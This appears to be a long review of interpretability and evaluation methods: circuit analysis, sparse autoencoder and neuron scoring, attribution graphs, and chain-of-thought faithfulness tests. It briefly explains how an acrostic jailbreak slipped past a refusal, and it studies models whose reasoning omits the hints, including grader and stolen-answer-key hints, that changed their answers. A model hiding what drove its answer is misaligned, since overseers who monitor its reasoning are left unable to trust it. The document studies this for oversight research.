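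Wang and colleagues compare their task to a model organism in biology, a convenient species that researchers study in great detail, often learning things that hold for other species. Studying their circuit revealed surprises, such as backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. It also led them to the prompts that raised the error rate to 23.4%, although they admit that someone could have found these prompts without it. Others defend simple tasks as a way to develop methods before trying harder tasks. The critique accepts such exploratory work but argues that it should not take up most of the field's effort.

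Some people who do this research call it "streetlight interpretability", the same image that Manski uses for economists. They chose the indirect object task partly because it has clearly defined steps, and they acknowledge that it is probably easier to interpret than most of what a language model does. MIB partly addresses this criticism by adding ARC, a benchmark that developers also use to test models' scientific knowledge and that hardly anyone had studied at the level of circuits.

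The restored heads are evidence that the model's mistakes on the indirect object task are not mostly noise. If they were, an account of how the model does the task well would not need to explain them. Feeding the altered signal about the repeated name into the original circuit was enough to reproduce 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors, so most of them share a cause that researchers can trace. Zhang and colleagues have no such explanation for the 56 errors that the larger circuit still missed, which may be noise or may depend on parts of the model that nobody has yet examined.

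## Sparse autoencoder features that are never scored

A model's designers lay out its attention heads and neurons before training, and a single head or neuron often seems to do several unrelated jobs. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) estimate that at least 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small do this. Many researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity with a few active features out of many, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. The largest autoencoders discussed below have about a million features. Researchers use language models to score a sample of these features, but several exclusion rules leave most of the sampled features unscored.

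### How an autoencoder produces features

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. An autoencoder approximates this list, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + … + fm × dm

Each d is a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers the autoencoder learned in training. Each f is zero or positive and gives the strength of that direction on the current token, and b is a constant. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) explains that there are far more directions than numbers in the list, and that training pushes the autoencoder to rebuild x accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero. A feature is one of these directions, and it fires on a token if its strength there is above zero. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B has about a million features, of which about 107 fire on an average token.

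Training does not give the features names. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually follow three steps:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text and collect passages on which the feature fires.
2. A language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "harmful requests".
3. Another language model gets the description and predicts whether the feature fires on new passages.

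The feature's interpretability score measures how good these predictions are. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) tested each description on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it did not, so guessing would score about 50%. For 500 features from a Gemma autoencoder, predictions of whether the feature fired anywhere in the passage scored 76%, and predictions of whether it fired on a highlighted word scored 81%.

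### Dead and rare features

Researchers call features dead if they never or almost never fire on the text being run, and usually leave them out of scoring. Kissane and colleagues judged 30 randomly chosen live features by hand for each layer of GPT-2 small, and found that 80% were interpretable on average, with a range from 60% to 97% across layers. These percentages exclude dead features, so if a quarter of all features were dead, 80% of the live ones would be 60% of the total.

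Leaving out dead features makes sense for explaining the model's outputs, since a feature that never fires contributes nothing to the sum above. It makes less sense for comparing two autoencoders of the same size, because the one with more dead features has wasted more of its capacity. The small samples are a bigger problem for individual layers than for all 12 combined. With 30 features, a layer's score of 80% could be off by about 14 points either way, but pooling the layers reduces this to about 4.

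Whether a feature looks dead also depends on how much text researchers run through the model. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) required at least 15 firing passages in 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. They acknowledge that this may miss important rare features. An auditor might care most about a feature that hardly ever fires on ordinary web text, such as one for requests to make a nerve agent.

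### Features that fail on shortened text

Tian and colleagues set out to measure how reliably a feature fires on texts similar to those it has already fired on. They call this sensitivity, and the usual score mostly misses it. For example, a feature that fires only on harmful requests could get an accurate description and a high score even if it fails to fire on half of them. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" doesn't fire when a more specific one such as "algebra" fires, because training rewards the autoencoder for using fewer features at once.

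For each feature, the researchers collected 15 passages, including the ten where it fired most strongly. They cut each passage down to the word on which the feature fired and ten tokens on either side, then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini write ten new passages like the shortened ones. They did not give the model a description of the feature, because in early trials descriptions were sometimes too general and made the feature less likely to fire on the new passages. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

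Many features did not fire even on their own shortened passages. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it still fired on at least 90% of them, since otherwise a low sensitivity might just reflect the cutting. This is a good reason, but the rule removed about 35% of features on average in autoencoders with 4,000 to 65,000 features, and far more in the larger ones for Gemma 2 2B:

| Features in the autoencoder | Features checked (average) | Features kept (average) | Removed |
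|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

Tian and colleagues started with 2,500 features from each of these autoencoders. Between 2% and 9% are missing from the second column, probably because they fired too rarely, so the shortened-text rule removed far more features than the rule against rare features.

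They say their filter may favour simpler features, which do not depend on longer context. Kissane and colleagues found features that respond to the general subject of a text, such as pets. Such a feature might need more than ten tokens of context, in which case the filter would remove it even if it worked perfectly on full documents.

For their main experiment, Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from one of the million-feature autoencoders, and 2,061 passed the filters. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Only 82 of those (6%) had a sensitivity of half or less, meaning they fired on at most half of the new passages; 23 fired on at most a fifth and 8 on none. Most features with good descriptions therefore passed this test too. Average sensitivity was lower in wider autoencoders, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

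The new passages that failed to trigger a feature might have been poor imitations of its real examples. Annotators checked this by comparing passages with the real examples, without knowing where each passage had come from. They rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. But the test may be at fault for three of the eight features with zero sensitivity, because their new passages began with the words meant to trigger the feature, which left no context before them.

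### Bounds for the million-feature autoencoder

Of the 2,061 features that remained, 65% had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. The bounds from the first section put the share among all 10,000 sampled features between 13%, if none of the 7,939 removed features would score that high, and 93%, if all of them would. The sampling error on the 65% is only about two percentage points.

The lower bound assumes that every removed feature would fail, which nobody has reason to expect, so it is not an estimate. Removed features may well fire on full-length passages, so researchers could still describe and score many of them. The bounds also count every feature equally, but someone who wants to explain a typical output would care more about features that fire often. The filters may remove a larger or smaller share of all firings than of all features.

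An appendix to the paper lists the smaller autoencoders' average sensitivity as 0.83 before the shortened-text rule and 0.98 after it. This 15-point rise may not measure the inflation, because the figures conflict with the rest of the paper. The appendix ranks standard (ReLU) autoencoders second highest of seven types, while the paper says they had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma. The figures may instead show how often features fire on their own shortened passages, which the rule forces up to at least 0.9.

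Bolik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about features that depend on context. They added adjectives to nouns, such as changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel", and found that this typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had fired on the noun. The features that switched off had slightly lower interpretability scores than those that stayed on. If features that fail on shortened text are similar, Tian and colleagues' filter inflates interpretability scores, but not by a huge amount. This is a weak basis for a guess, though, because cutting a passage is different from adding an adjective.

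*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jedryszek and Crook (2026), shows how much a filter can change the pass rate, because it also scores the features that the filter removes. Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins. To avoid the cost of having a language model judge every feature, Jedryszek and Crook tried keeping only those that reappeared when the autoencoder was retrained from different random starting points. In the test, the language model was given five protein fragments and had to pick the one that did not make the feature fire. Of the 17 features that the filter kept, 9 (53%) passed, compared with 17 of all 141 features (12%), so reporting only the kept features would have inflated the pass rate by 41 percentage points.

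The filter also removed some of the most interesting of the 17 features that passed, including four of the five that matched functional sites in proteins, such as places where zinc binds. It kept 6 of the 7 that responded at least weakly to many occurrences of one amino acid, but only 3 of the 10 that responded to an amino acid in particular contexts. Yet the descriptions of the context-dependent features were more accurate. Jedryszek and Crook checked the descriptions' claims about context against protein databases, and 9 of 10 held up for these features, compared with 2 of the 6 they could test for the other group. These are tiny samples from one layer of one model, but they suggest that features a filter removes can be harder to find without being harder to describe.

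### Strong and weak activations

Even a scored feature may be scored on only part of what it does. If the passages used for the description are mostly those where the feature fires most strongly, they show the feature at its clearest. Decile sampling is meant to fix this by sorting a feature's activations by strength, dividing them into ten equal groups and drawing passages from every group. Paulo and colleagues used four passages from each decile to write a description and five to test it.

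Descriptions were less accurate for weaker activations, and accuracy fell faster for autoencoders than for transcoders. A transcoder is a similar network that learns to predict the output of one part of a model from its input. On the small model Pythia 160M, transcoders scored 85% on the highlighted-word test and autoencoders scored 75%. The gap would probably have been smaller if the test had used only the strongest activations.

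A low score can also mean that the language model wrote a bad description of a clear feature. To avoid this problem, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features without descriptions in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They showed an evaluator five passages, four from the same decile of a feature's activations and one that did not activate the feature, and asked which was the intruder. The researchers served as the human evaluators and tested 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time in the strongest deciles, compared with 20% for guessing. Using only the strongest activations would therefore have inflated the score by about 13 points. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet correlated closely with the human scores (0.84), so researchers could use it to test many more features.

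In another version, the feature fired on all five passages, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, the intruder would be impossible to spot. When the intruder came from the weakest decile and the other four passages from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked it out 51% of the time, so a description of the strong activations may not fit the weak ones.

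Both methods still leave out rare features. The intruder test needs at least four passages from each decile, or 40 in total, compared with the 15 that Tian and colleagues required.

### Are individual neurons understandable after all?

Several researchers argued in 2026 that autoencoders may be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues had already found in MIB that autoencoder features were no better than neurons for locating a quantity inside a model.

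In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "neuron poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

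The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the audit includes, as a footnote to the essay explains. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak an activation the auditor still includes and on how broadly a job is defined. Cammarata regards the weak responses as natural offshoots of the main job. Cammarata also says that a single score matters little and is there mainly because early readers wanted a number.

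*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay, gives a better reason to concentrate on strong activations. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, by only 2.9%. Few of the exclusions described so far come with a test of how much the missing part matters. But loss is an average over ordinary text, so it could stay low even if weak activations were important for a few unusual outputs, much as the indirect object circuit's failure to reproduce certain errors barely affected overall agreement.

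The result may also be less impressive for other models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and Tigges and colleagues did not alter the one expert that is always on. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest had to keep 21.5%. Because the largest has far more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

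Tigges and colleagues also report that their descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire on a passage, when the alternative is random text. This comparison is fairly easy because most random passages are unrelated to any given neuron's subject. One of their neurons responds mostly to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could still do well on the test, since tornado passages would seldom come up.

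In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still fire on unrelated texts without doing this. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron adds the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John", so the standard scoring procedure would have missed what the two uses have in common. The 1% measures something different from Cammarata's 90% of neuron poles and is a share of sampled cases, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

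Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A detection test is closer to what an auditor needs than a description of a neuron's strongest activations, because it also counts the harmful passages that don't activate the neuron.

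## Attribution graphs, short prompts and selected successes

An attribution graph is an attempt to show what features contributed to a particular answer, which cannot be learned from their meanings alone. It traces one output token back through the features that led to it, as far as the words of the prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, described the method in *Circuit Tracing*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, applied it to the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They presented their results as case studies and told readers that the cases were successes. Later researchers have used some of the same prompts to test new methods.

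### From "Austin" back to "Dallas"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorised the answer.

Between its attention layers, a language model has MLP layers, which process the information at each token. The researchers trained a transcoder with 30 million features to imitate the MLP layers. They then ran the prompt, recorded which features fired, and calculated how much each one added to each later one:

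contribution of s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature fires with strength 4 and has a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1 and an unexplained remainder contributes 1, half of the input to "say Austin" comes from "Texas" and a quarter is unexplained. The researchers build a graph by repeating this calculation backwards from the output to the prompt. They then remove its weakest parts and group similar features by hand.

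In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Lindsey and colleagues checked this on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the model named other state capitals, and when they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento".

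### Fixed attention and unexplained error

Ameisen and colleagues fix the model's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values on the prompt. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In their example, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph for the answer "B" shows that the model attended to option B but not how it identified 1945 as correct.

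*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this gap made the graphs useless for many prompts. The paper extends the method to attention and finds that, on this question, certain attention heads favour tokens where "correct answer" features are active. Its evidence is another set of case studies, so it is unclear how many more prompts the extension would explain.

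The transcoder also copies the model's MLP layers imperfectly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the model chose the same next token as before 50% of the time. They counted only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Leaving out the confident predictions removes easy tokens and probably lowers the score, while leaving out the wrong ones may raise it.

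A graph of a single prompt includes an error node wherever the transcoder and the model differ. These nodes make the final output match the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. In one case, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

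### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published examples "success cases" and a biased sample. In the terms of the first section, coverage is about 25%, the success rate on the published cases is 100%, and the rate on the others is zero, because they were left out for failing. A reader who took the case studies as typical would overestimate the success rate by about 75 percentage points.

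The quarter is a rough figure. Lindsey and colleagues say it is hard to quantify, and they do not report how many prompts they tried or define "satisfying". They also chose the prompts themselves, so the rate on ordinary requests could be quite different. They say each successful case study captures only a small fraction of what the model does. In their study of rhyming, they found features for a planned rhyming word in about half of the poems. The model may not have planned rhymes in the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

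They also list the kinds of prompt on which the method tends to fail:

| Kind of prompt | Why the graph fails |
|---|---|
| More than about 100 tokens long | The team had not scaled the method further, and longer prompts can give more complicated graphs |
| Needs many internal reasoning steps | Tracing loses information at each step, and the errors compound |
| No single decisive output token | Each graph explains one token, and it may be unclear which to choose |
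| Obscure names or disguised wording | The transcoder has no features for them, so error nodes dominate |
| Asks why the model did *not* do something, such as refuse | By default, the graph shows only active features |
| The answer repeats an earlier word | The graph shows a direct link from that word and little else |

Safety auditors are likely to meet many of these prompts. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into answering a harmful request, may involve both disguised wording and a refusal that did not happen. Lindsey and colleagues did explain one jailbreak, in which the user hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of four other words. Their graph suggests that the model spelled the word out piece by piece without registering what it meant.

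But they warn that the method could easily miss a safety problem, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a model's internals are good enough to deal with its most serious failures.

### The same short prompts in later work

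Reading one graph by hand can take an hour or two, so several later projects automate the grouping and labelling of features. To check the automated results, researchers need graphs that people already understand, and the graph for the state-capital question is the obvious choice.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used Gemma 2 2B to test a method first posted in 2025 on four kinds of two-step factual question. They suppressed the features labelled as belonging to one answer, boosted those belonging to another, and counted a success if the model switched to the second answer. The last column shows the results with random features instead.

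| Question | Pairs tested | Hits | Hits with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labels contain information, since random features did far worse. But Birardi and Paulo developed the method on state capitals, and it did much worse on two of the three new questions. Pooling all the pairs would give a hit rate of about 70%, because 89% of them are about capitals, compared with 53% if each question counted equally. All four questions are short factual prompts. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post about the project, does not claim that the method works on long chains of thought, adversarial prompts or larger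 models.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also used the state-capital prompts to check their automated system. They then found groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful medical advice, so not all later work is limited to easy facts.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do the grouping. On 15 reference graphs that came with a public software package, its groups scored about as well as human ones or better. Their system also found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. The 100 included questions that the model had answered wrongly, which many circuit researchers leave out. But on arithmetic, the system's labels were too coarse to describe the steps that earlier researchers had found.

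Another way to avoid reading graphs by hand is to compare their statistics. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) studies models that answer questions using retrieved documents, and compares the graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers in each dataset. This puts the model's mistakes back in the sample, though the even split does not show how common they are.

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used graph statistics to predict whether each line of code written by Gemma 2 2B was correct. Given one correct and one incorrect line of Python, their classifier gave the incorrect one the higher error score about 80% of the time, while measures of the model's confidence did little better than chance. They skipped prompts longer than 550 characters but did not report how many, and they kept at most 8,192 features per graph.

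### Why length is a real obstacle

Ameisen and colleagues report that about 100 features fire on each token on average. A ten-token prompt therefore has about 1,000 active features and up to 500,000 connections between them. With 100 tokens the maximum is about 50 million, and with 10,000 tokens it is about 500 billion, which would take a terabyte to store at two bytes each. Removing the weaker nodes makes a graph easier to read but less complete. In one example, a stricter setting reduced a graph from 236 nodes to 55, and its completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, fell from 0.87 to 0.70.

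Long outputs are a separate problem. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar point out that standard methods for studying a model's internals explain a single token, while a chain of thought can use thousands. Explaining every token in a 2,000-token chain would take 2,000 graphs. Reading them at two hours each would take one person about two years of full-time work.

Researchers have tried to reduce this work. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes building a graph for each sentence by tracing only selected tokens, which leaves out what happened at the others. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* introduces a tool that analyses a whole span of output at once and is over 130 times faster than previous methods. The tool traces an answer back to the parts of the input that mattered, but it doesn't show the features in between.

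Shortening the text is also risky. In an experiment on what makes neurons fire, Arora and colleagues cut web documents to 128 tokens and found that the eight preceding tokens could explain most of a neuron's activity only in the first three layers. This supports the worry that Tian and colleagues' ten-token cut removed features that depend on longer context.

CodeCircuit offers some evidence that longer inputs are not always harder. Its score rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. But once a line broke the task's requirements, the labelling rule marked every later line as wrong too, so errors were concentrated towards the end of a program. Graphs also tend to grow as the text before them gets longer, so the classifier may partly have been detecting how far down the program a line was.

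CodeCircuit's limit of 550 characters is about 140 tokens, assuming roughly four characters per token. That is less than a fifth of the length of the average film review in ERASER. A 3,000-token chain of thought would be more than 20 times the limit. An AI agent's record of one task can contain many such chains, along with the output of every tool it used, so the limit would exclude almost every agent record.

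### What the case studies can establish

Lindsey and colleagues defend their choice of examples by comparing the method to a microscope, which people judge by what they discover with it. One good example is enough to show that a mechanism exists. For instance, they had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, but found that features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line ending in that word. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit" instead.

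To avoid fooling themselves, the researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of their experiments, and tried to choose the case studies before running them. They also report results that did not fit their explanation. For example, activating "unknown name" features should have made the model decline to answer a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, but it did not.

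This is a good defence of the original paper, which claims only that certain mechanisms exist in certain examples. It is a weaker defence for researchers who use the same examples to test a new method. If an automated system finds "Texas" in the Dallas graph, it has reproduced a known result on a prompt that became famous because its graph was readable. The system might do much worse on a prompt that nobody has managed to explain.

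Patel and colleagues came closest to trying the method on prompts that nobody had chosen for their readable graphs. They collected 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, filtered out those with predictable next words, and had their system label the graphs. A language model then rated how interesting the graphs were. The researchers reviewed ten by hand and found two interesting.

This is not a success rate, because 990 graphs went unreviewed and the number of interesting ones could be anywhere from 2 to 992. The number is probably well under 200, since the language model was supposed to pick the most promising graphs and only two of its ten picks were interesting. A graph can also explain an output well without being interesting. The snippets were one or two sentences long, and no published study appears to measure how often attribution graphs succeed on long prompts.

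## Chain-of-thought tests that count only changed answers

Nobody can yet trace a whole chain of thought through a model's internals, so researchers usually test the model using only its inputs and outputs. In the most common test, they add a hint that may sway the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The score covers only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, which are often a minority.

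### The hint test and its denominator

An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, records its answer, say C, and then asks again with a hint added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model now answers B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the professor. If the model stays with C or switches to A or D, the test leaves the question out of the score.

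Suppose the experimenter asks 1,000 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer on 300, and its reasoning mentions the hint on 90 of those. The score is 90/300, or 30%, and the other 700 questions do not affect it. On some of the 700, the hint had no effect, so there was nothing to mention. On others, the hint may have made the hinted answer more likely, but not enough for the model to choose it. If the hint had some influence on all 1,000 questions, the share where the reasoning mentions it is between 9% and 79%, using the bounds from the first section.

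The best-known results come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Their main results, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), were that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

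Models sometimes change their answers by chance, and an explanation need not mention a hint that the model did not use. Chen and colleagues correct for this by assuming that a chance switch is equally likely to land on any of the other options. In the example above, suppose the model also switched to one of the two unhinted options on 40 questions, or 20 per option. Then about 20 of the 300 switches to the hinted answer were probably chance too. Removing them raises the score to 90/280, or 32%.

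This correction is too small when the hint points to the right answer, because a model that tries again is more likely to give the right answer than a random one. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), where "CoT" stands for chain of thought. It asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 GPQA questions twice without any hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, and it got 16 of those (31%) right the second time. If the second round had included correct hints, the test would have counted those 16 switches as caused by the hints and marked the model as unfaithful for not mentioning them.

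### Twelve models and five kinds of hint

Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, always hinting at a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint added text to the prompt. A sixth moved the hinted answer to the top of the list, and Young left its 186 answer switches out of the main score because that hint added no words for the reasoning to refer to.

The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 (34%) of the 29,880 runs with the five text hints. They acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those 10,276 runs, for a score of 69.7%. Scores for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

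| What the hint claims | Runs in which the model switched | Switches in which it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 11% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34% | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 26% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 47% | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 54% | 79.4% |

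The models acknowledged the last two hints most often. These hints also changed the most answers, so they count most toward the overall score. If each kind of hint counted equally, the score would be 63%. The hint about an earlier conversation appears in a fifth of the runs but accounts for only 6% of the changed answers.

The choice of judge matters even more. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the 69.7% figure by reading each chain of thought and deciding whether the answer depended on the hint. A keyword search followed by a vote among three other models gave 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under one procedure and first under the other, although Young reports that the models' ranking was stable across the two. The three voting models also saw only 4,000 characters of reasoning, or about 1,000 tokens, while one model's median chain was 3,818 tokens long, so they could have missed a late mention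 that the keyword search did not catch.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient and the model may have changed in the meantime. The higher score should therefore not be read as progress.

The result also depends on which text the judge reads. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers.

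### Different rules for which questions count

In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, then hint at a wrong answer. A model that switches to the hinted answer has probably followed the hint. They also use open-ended questions, such as the next number in a sequence, so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer by chance. There are good reasons for these choices, but keeping only questions the model already gets right could exclude many others. On five other sets of puzzles, their models answered only 34% to 47% correctly.

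CRoS rewards a model during training when shuffling the steps of its reasoning would make its answer less likely. The idea is that a model that relies on its reasoning will also mention more of what influenced it. After this training, Gemma 3 4B acknowledged 34.0% of the hints that changed its answer, compared with 20.2% before training and 18.8% after ordinary training on correct answers. When Yu and colleagues counted only explicit mentions of the hint's source or the hinted answer, the figures were 26.0% after CRoS, 12.1% before training and 13.3% after ordinary training.

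But the trained model also seems to follow hints more often. Yu and colleagues report that its sycophancy rate, averaged across the same four kinds of hint, rose from 0.106 to 0.218. If this rate is the share of questions on which the model adopts the hinted answer, the untrained model would follow about 106 hints per 1,000 questions and leave about 85 of them unacknowledged. The trained model would follow 218 and leave about 144 unacknowledged. Its score is higher because acknowledged switches grew by a larger proportion than unacknowledged ones, but someone relying on its reasoning would encounter more unacknowledged switches than before.

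*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule, because it needs examples of reasoning that conceals a hint. It keeps a question only if the model answers wrongly without the hint, answers correctly with it, and never mentions the hint. Only three cases were rejected for mentioning the hint. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggest that in some of the remaining cases, the model could have got the question right just by trying a second time.

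In all four of the following studies, a question also counts only if the model gives the hinted answer when it sees the hint.

| Study | Answer without the hint | Hinted answer | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | Right or wrong | Wrong | None |
| Yu and colleagues | Right | Wrong | The question is open-ended |
| *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* | Wrong | Right | The reasoning never mentions the hint |
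| METR | Wrong in all ten tries | Right | The model can decipher the hint and usually uses it |

Whether the hint is right or wrong has a large effect on the score. A replication later in 2026 tested both kinds on 30 models, and all of them acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 points. The gap fell to 19 points when the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. Models may therefore have left many of the right hints unacknowledged because they did not need them.

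### Hints that take some working out

The hints in most of these tests state the answer outright, so a model can use them without reasoning. METR tested whether chains of thought are more informative when the model has to work the hint out. One of its 131 hints was a fake software update that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR also told the model to answer immediately, with no chain of thought, and classed a hint as requiring reasoning if the model then gave the right answer at most 1% of the time.

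METR found 21,272 runs with clues of this kind, and in only three did the model plausibly fail both to show its working and to mention the clue. Even in those three, the model may have solved the original problem. This standard is looser than the hint test's, since a chain of thought passes if it contains every major step, even if it doesn't admit to using a clue or gives a false source for its numbers. Under a stricter standard that required mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on hard clues.

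METR also gave the reasoning to another model, OpenAI's o3, without showing it the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. In response, o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs with a clue and 96.2% of those without. Its detection rate was still about 99% when the clue was so easy that the first model needed no reasoning to understand it. A chain of thought can therefore omit the clue and still show that the model used one, for instance by reaching the answer to a very hard problem without solving it.

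METR had to filter heavily to get these results. It took 199 hard maths problems from competitions and existing test sets, modified them to have whole-number answers and, for each model, removed any that the model solved in ten tries. It kept only clues that the model could decipher at least 95% of the time. By default, models ignored many clues in more than 85% of runs, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed them to use the clues, then kept only the clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time. For a Qwen model, it had to accept 60% to 70%.

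Telling models to use every clue solves one selection problem but may create another. If METR had kept only the rare runs in which a model chose to use a clue, models might have been unusually likely to hide the clue in those runs. But a model following this instruction has less reason to hide the clue, and METR acknowledges that its prompt may have made models mention clues unusually often. The result is good evidence that models tend to write down reasoning they need, but weaker evidence about a model that has decided on its own to do something its users would object to.

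Simple influences remain a problem, and some matter a great deal. METR gives the example of a model that considers an applicant's protected characteristics when reviewing a résumé. The model doesn't need to work anything out to do this, so its written reasoning may not show it.

### Can reasoning be faithful without naming the hint?

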